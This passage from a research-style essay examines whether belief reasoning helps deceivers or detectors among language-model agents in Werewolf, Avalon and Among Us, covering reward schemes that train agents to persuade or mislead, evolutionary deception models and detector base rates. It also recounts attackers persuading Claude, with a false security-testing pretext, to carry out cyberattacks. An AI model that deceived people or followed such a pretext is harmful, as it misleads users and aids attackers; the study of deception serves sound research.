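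Neither experiment is a clean test of theory of mind. ReCon changes the model as well as the prompt, and the Werewolf module covers only first-order beliefs, so it leaves out reasoning about other players' suspicions, which a liar needs most. The evil players might well have gained from the module if they had learned from it who suspected them instead of who their partners were.

### Training agents instead of prompting them

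Belief reasoning can also be built in through training. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a game based on Among Us without any examples of human conversation. To improve listening, they trained crewmates to predict the impostor from the discussion. To improve speaking, they rewarded each crewmate's message according to how far it moved the other crewmates' beliefs towards the true impostor.

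For example, suppose three listeners assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true impostor. After a crewmate's message, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Their sum rises from 0.9 to 1.4, so the message earns a reward of 0.5. The reward uses the impostor's true identity, which is available to the game program but not to the players.

This reward directly trains an agent to change minds, and it measures persuasion much more closely than a win rate does. It doesn't measure honesty, because a crewmate who invented a sighting of the real impostor would earn as much as one who truthfully reported a sighting. With its sign reversed, the reward would train an impostor to draw suspicion away from itself, so the method favours neither side in principle.

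Sarkar and colleagues report that their training doubled the crew's win rates compared with standard reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for playing the game well but not for useful messages. In the two-by-two test, this is a gain for the good side alone. The ReCon figures show how much of such a gain can disappear once the opponents get the same help.

Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent for both sides of Werewolf using latent space policy optimization. Learning algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind DeepRole, need a fixed list of possible moves, but a player in Werewolf can say anything. The researchers therefore sort the language model's speeches into a limited number of strategies and run the algorithm on those. They then fine-tune the model to prefer speeches that fit the strategies the algorithm chose, and repeat the cycle with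 the improved model. They report that the agent got better with each cycle and beat earlier Werewolf agents.

The method has no separate step in which the agent estimates what others believe, so better results on either side would be evidence that strategic training in general helps, rather than theory of mind. An agent that learns when to claim to be the seer may do well without representing what other players suspect.

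Training both sides together also makes progress hard to see. If the werewolves and villagers improve at the same rate, their win rates stay the same, as they nearly did in the made-up example with the 2-point net change. Researchers can measure the progress by saving a copy of the model before training and playing all four pairings of trained and untrained werewolves and villagers. The untrained model would then take the place of the agent without a belief module. To isolate the effect of belief reasoning, they would also need a version trained for the same number of games without the belief rewards.

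## Whether belief reasoning favours liars or those who detect them

The two experiments closest to a full two-by-two test had different results. ReCon helped both sides by similar amounts in Avalon, while the belief module in Werewolf did little for a good side that had it alone and seemed to hurt the werewolves who had it. With so little direct evidence, any answer has to rest partly on general arguments about deception. There are reasonable arguments that belief reasoning favours liars, that it favours detectors, and that it favours neither.

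The claim that belief reasoning favours one side is easy to confuse with the claim that one side has the easier job. A werewolf may have an easier job than a villager whether or not either of them reasons about beliefs. An argument that belief reasoning favours the werewolf needs a reason why the werewolf would gain more from it than the villager would.

### The case for liars

A werewolf knows from the start who the werewolves are, so it can devote nearly all its reasoning to what the other players believe. A villager has to work out both who the werewolves are and what they want the village to think, and a mistake about their identity usually causes a mistake about their intentions.

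The werewolf also chooses the message that the villagers have to judge. If it has a good idea of whom each villager suspects, it can accuse the player most of them already somewhat distrust, or make a claim that nobody can check.

A lie also doesn't have to convince everyone. Suppose two werewolves and four villagers are alive, and the vote is between Ann, a villager, and Walt, a werewolf. Both werewolves vote for Ann, and Ann votes for Walt. Each of the other three villagers has an even chance of believing the werewolves. Ann is voted out if at least two of the three believe them, which happens half the time. Walt is voted out only if none of the three does, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise the vote is a tie. Walt is more likely than Ann to be voted out only if each of the three resists the lie at least about two times in three.

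Liars also benefit from trust, because people normally assume others are honest, according to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, summarise the theory as saying that people in everyday conversation are usually not trying to detect deception. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, note that agents can sustain cooperation among deceivers by trusting strangers less, but that overcoming the default takes mental effort. Listeners have to make that effort in every conversation, while liars have to make an effort only when they lie.

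The werewolf has most of these advantages even without a belief module. It already knows the roles, so it gains little from a module that estimates them, which may be why the module that Gao and colleagues built did not help their werewolves. The rules set the arithmetic of the vote, which is the same either way. Trust by default should also be weakest in a game where players know from the rules that some of them are lying, although the models in Yang and colleagues' accusation study still believed wolves they had come to trust.

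The argument that belief reasoning favours liars is stronger if it rests on the difficulty of lying. Sarkadi and colleagues draw on interpersonal deception theory, in which planning a lie takes mental effort, that effort causes the liar to leak information, and skilled communicators leak less. Second-order belief reasoning helps reduce these leaks, and ReCon used it to check each draft message for them. In the published example the check protected Merlin, but a werewolf needs the same protection. Honest players without secrets have nothing to leak, so this part of a belief module helps the evil side more.

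### The case for detectors

The good side has more players, and they can pool what they notice, while a lone werewolf has no teammates to combine its gains from belief reasoning with. Suppose five villagers must choose between two suspects, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of them will be right 68% of the time. If belief reasoning raises each villager to 70%, the majority will be right 84% of the time, so a 10-point gain for each villager becomes a gain of about 15 points for the group.

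This depends on the villagers making different mistakes. If four of them copy the fifth, the group is right only as often as that one player is. Villagers copied in this way in the game where three of them repeated the seer's accusation word for word. Even without copying each other, villagers that run on the same language model and use the same belief prompt may well misread the same speech in the same way.

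Facts also constrain lies. A werewolf who claims on the first day to be the seer has to produce findings that fit every later death and vote, without knowing what those will be. The real seer only has to report what happened. Each new fact can expose the liar but not the honest player, so a listener who keeps track of everyone's claims should gain as the game goes on. The size of this gain depends on the supply of facts, which is better in Avalon than in Werewolf. A liar can also avoid the problem by being vague, since a vague statement fits almost any set of facts. Most of the impostors that Milkowski and Weninger studied were vague.

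Detection has another advantage in training because the game program can check a detector's answers against the players' actual roles. Saad and colleagues' detector improved most when its rewards depended on naming the evil players. Lies have no equivalent correct answer, because a sentence that reassures one listener may alarm another.

But a program can also record how far a lie changed its listeners' beliefs and reward the liar for that. Reversing Sarkar and colleagues' reward for crewmates would do this. The correct answers are also of limited use if the detector learns the habits of particular liars. Training did not reliably help Saad and colleagues' detectors solve more of the human games.

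Detectors can also organise themselves. Sarkadi and colleagues simulated this with a public goods game, in which members of a group may pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally among everyone. Here the pool stands for shared knowledge. If M members play and M_C of them contribute c each, everyone receives

r × c × M_C / M,

where r is the factor by which the pool grows. With five members, c = 1 and r = 3, everyone who contributes ends up 2 ahead if all of them do. If one member only pretends to contribute, each share falls to 2.4, so the four contributors end up 1.4 ahead and the pretender 2.4 ahead, before any taxes or fines.

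Ordinary punishers fine members who openly refuse to contribute, but they don't catch a deceiver who appears to have contributed. Sarkadi and colleagues therefore added interrogators, who can expose and penalise deceivers. Cooperation recovered when societies had institutions that investigated both open free-riding and deception case by case, without a central authority. This result is encouraging for detectors, but the agents in the model do not reason about one another. How much a deceiver loses by deceiving depends on parameters for mental effort, leakage and skill, so the model tests the value of investigation, not of theory of mind. Investigating also lowers an agent's payoff, and investigators may do worse than those who don't investigate.

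### Why the gains might cancel out

If the same ability serves both sides and each side responds to the other, any lead should be temporary. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) demonstrates this with simulated buyers and sellers who reason recursively about each other and want only to maximise their own rewards. The buyers learn to make choices that reveal less about what they want, and the sellers learn to reinterpret those choices or ignore them. An interview published by AIhub gives a simple example, in which an agent that prefers apples convinces others that it prefers oranges to get a discount coupon, and the others learn to give less weight to what it tells them.

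Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, simulated the same process in whole populations. In his Evolutionary Deception Game, some agents deceive and others investigate deception, with varying levels of theory of mind, and successful strategies become more common. Investigators came to dominate deceivers only when they reasoned one level higher. This produced a cycle in which deception drove the population towards higher levels of theory of mind. Higher levels affected deceivers and investigators differently, and the outcome also depended on population size and on social learning, the tendency to copy others who are doing better.

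Song and colleagues use a related game with payoffs simple enough to work out by hand. It has deceivers, truth-tellers who never check anything, and honest investigators who check what others tell them. A successful deception is worth β = 0.5, deceiving subtracts θ from a player's payoff, and checking subtracts γ = 0.25. The table gives the payoff to the player in each row when θ = 0.4 and there is no extra penalty for exposure.

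| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Investigator | +0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

The payoffs measure how much better one player does than the other. A truth-teller does better than an investigator because the investigator loses points on an unnecessary check. Deceivers therefore beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators, and investigators beat deceivers. Deceivers become common while most agents are trusting, investigators then replace them, and once deceivers are rare, checking is no longer worthwhile. The cycle requires a cost of deception between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range deceivers beat both other types, and above it they lose to both.

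The researchers ran this game with 900 agents who tended to copy more successful partners, and fixed the strategy of some of them. On a square grid, making 13% of agents permanent truth-tellers raised the share of deceivers among the rest to about 85%, because the deceivers had a steady supply of victims. Making 29% of agents permanent investigators raised the share of truth-tellers among the rest to about 66%. Fixing more agents than this in either role weakened the effect. A good side therefore needs some members who investigate, because those who are only honest are easy to deceive.

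This simulation assumes that investigators never make mistakes, and its agents don't model one another's minds. It therefore explains why strategies might cycle, but doesn't show that better belief reasoning would cause the cycling. Its penalty for exposure is also misleading. At θ = 0.4, a penalty setting of 0.8 reduces the deceiver's loss to an investigator from 0.15 to 0.03, so the penalty's failure to end the cycle doesn't show whether punishment works.

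A race of this kind needs both sides to use the same ability. Arbilly, Weissman and colleagues (2014), in *An arms race between producers and scroungers*, reached that conclusion from a model of animals that forage in groups, where some find food and others steal it. Methods of stealing and of guarding against theft kept evolving as long as both used the same cognitive capacity. ReCon meets this condition because it gives both sides much the same procedure, but a list of suspects doesn't meet it. In Minecraft Among Us, Ahn and colleagues found that models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, which is some sign of a shared ability.

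### Where the race stops

People reason about each other to a limited depth. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed a model in which players differ in how many steps of strategic thinking they do. Players who do no steps choose at random, one-step players respond to players who choose at random, and players who do more steps assume that everyone else does fewer than they do. An average of 1.5 steps fitted the results of many experimental games. Under the distribution used in the model, that average puts about 22% of people at zero steps, 33% at one, 25% at two and 19% at three or more. These steps are not quite the same as orders of belief, but similar limits appear in experiments on theory of mind. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had people play a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which they could first signal what they would do.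 The players lied in most rounds and tended to use no more than second-order theory of mind.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) argue in *Theory of Mind* that reasoning about others' beliefs to only a limited depth can be adaptive, because more sophisticated players cannot fully exploit simpler ones. In the simulations in Alon's *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (2023), deep recursive reasoning produced successful deception and reasonable scepticism when agents' depths were well matched. But agents whose theory of mind was too sophisticated became paranoid, and lost trust and rewards as a result.

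Limits on how deeply people reason about each other's beliefs may favour liars. If an investigator has to reason one level above the deceiver, and few people go beyond two levels, a deceiver who reaches the second level is usually safe. Going by the step counts above, only about one person in five could out-think such a deceiver. This limit may not apply to language models, since a researcher can always add a prompt for another level. But each extra level relies on guesses made at earlier levels, and Karpov and colleagues' agents were already poor at estimating who suspected them.

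A listener can sometimes manage without the extra level of belief reasoning. In the method from Alon's *ℵ-IPOMDP*, an agent notices when its opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any opponent it knows how to model. It then stops relying on its beliefs about that opponent and plays defensively, which makes deception less worthwhile. In Werewolf, an agent using this method would refuse to follow a player whose behaviour it can't make sense of, without first working out what that player is trying to do.

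However, Song and colleagues, citing Sarkadi's 2023 simulation, point out that such defences work only against deceivers who care about their own payoff. Higher costs can't deter someone who will accept a loss to do better than the victim. The two sides in a hidden-role game have exactly opposed interests, so anything that hurts the village helps the werewolves. These games are therefore among the worst places for a detector to rely on deterrence.

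Even if the gains to liars and detectors cancel out, one side may still have an advantage. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, discusses a predator that attracts prey by imitating their mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the signal no longer misleads them. But if mates and predators send it equally often, the prey can't use it to tell which one is sending it.

The same could happen to a claim to be the seer. If werewolves make the claim as readily as real seers do, it no longer misleads the village or informs it. This favours the werewolves, because a village with no information wins only about 3% of the time in the nine-player game with three werewolves described earlier. The good side therefore needs to do more than match each of the werewolves' improvements, since an arms race that makes all speech uninformative helps the evil side. It has to keep some source of information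 that werewolves can't imitate.

### Evidence from poker, children and everyday cheating

If theory of mind helps more with lying than with detection, or the reverse, the difference might also appear in other settings, such as poker. *Readable Minds* (2026) describes 20 experiments in which language-model agents played poker with or without memory of earlier play and with or without expert knowledge. Agents with memory progressed to predicting their opponents and, at the top of the study's scale, to modelling them recursively, while agents without memory stayed at the bottom in every run. Only agents with memory used deception that relied on a model of the opponent. Agents without expert knowledge modelled their opponents equally well but deceived them less precisely.

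This is evidence that modelling opponents and deceiving them are linked, though part of the link is true by definition, since an agent with no model of its opponent can't base a deception on one. The experiment also changed the agents' memory, which poker players need for other reasons, including noticing that someone bluffs too often. The same ability might have made the agents better at calling bluffs, which a result about deception can't rule out.

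*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) treats advanced theory of mind as a safety risk, partly because it could allow more sophisticated deception. As one example, it cites Staab and colleagues, who found that models can accurately infer writers' age, gender, education and income level from their text, even when it has been anonymised. A manipulator could use these inferences to tailor a message. However, they concern a writer's personal traits rather than beliefs, and a fraud investigator could use them just as well to spot someone writing under a false identity.

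Research on people is no more conclusive. Sylwester (2012) considered whether differences in theory of mind might explain why some people are better at telling cooperators from cheats. But theory of mind has at least two components, which depend on different neural mechanisms, and someone may be good at reading faces but poor at working out what people believe, or the reverse. Text-only games mostly require the second skill, so a link between theory of mind and lie detection in people who can see each other might not carry over to agents that exchange messages.

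The idea of an arms race was used earlier to explain human intelligence, and one test with children gave it little support. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* used a resource-sharing game with 3- to 7-year-olds to compare two theories of how human mental abilities evolved. One says that competition in strategic social reasoning drove their evolution, while the other gives the main role to learning from others as useful knowledge accumulated. The results favoured the learning theory. This is a reason to be careful about treating the simulations as descriptions of how people came to lie and catch liars, though arms races could still occur between agents set up to compete.

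### What changes outside a game

Players in hidden-role games know how many liars there are, which makes detection far easier. A detector might catch 80% of liars and wrongly flag 20% of honest speakers. In a seven-player game with two liars, it would flag on average 1.6 liars and 1 honest player, so 1.6 / 2.6 = 62% of its flags would be right. Among 100 speakers of whom one is lying, the same detector would flag on average 0.8 liars and 19.8 honest speakers, so only 0.8 / 20.6 = 4% of its flags would be right, because a smaller proportion of the speakers are liars.

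The next table gives the share of flags that are right for some better detectors.

| Liars caught | Honest speakers wrongly flagged | 2 liars among 7 | 1 liar among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 62% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 86% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 98% | 62% |

Catching every liar barely helps when liars are rare. To be as reliable among the 100 speakers as it was in the game, the detector has to cut its false alarms from one honest speaker in five to one in 200. Trust by default looks much more reasonable here because a person who assumes that everyone is honest will be right about 99 of the 100 speakers, while the original detector will be right about 80. The detector may still be the better choice if missing a single lie would be disastrous, but then the listener has to accept many false accusations.

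Several pieces of evidence can make up for a low base rate if they are independent. Each flag from the original detector multiplies the odds of lying by four. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, three flags raise the probability of a lie to 39%, and four raise it to 72%. But a nervous or evasive honest speaker may set off the detector every time, and the fourth flag then adds little to the first.

When the number of liars is known, evidence about one player also changes how likely the others are to be lying. This is why, in the Avalon example, A's suspicion of D and E rose when its suspicion of B and C fell. Outside a game, one stranger's honesty is usually no evidence about the next stranger's. Much of how systems like GRAIL work depends on a fixed number of liars, which a detector for ordinary conversation would not have.

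Players also know what the liars want. A werewolf wants to eliminate villagers and stay in the game, so a villager can consider whether an accusation would benefit a werewolf. Mittal's Jester, who wants to be voted out, was enough to disrupt this reasoning. Outside games, a person may lie to make money, protect a friend, be polite or avoid embarrassment, and a listener has to consider all of these motives before working out what the speaker wants them to think. This probably makes second-order belief reasoning less useful to detectors than to liars, since liars know their own aims.

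Saad and colleagues cite an attack from a 2025 Anthropic report that combines both problems. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and it went on to carry out their cyberattacks. Real security testers make similar requests, so the story gave an innocent motive for suspicious instructions. Unlike a villager, Claude also had no rule guaranteeing that someone in the conversation was an enemy.

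Finally, the games permit lying. Outside a game, liars who are caught may lose a job or a reputation, and many care more about that than about defeating the person they deceive, so having more to lose can deter them. Checking claims could therefore work better in ordinary life than in Werewolf, even when each check is less reliable.

The harm from a mistaken accusation changes too. In Werewolf, it removes an innocent player until the next game. The detector in the first row of the table, applied to 1,000 speakers of whom ten are lying, would accuse 198 honest people to catch eight liars.
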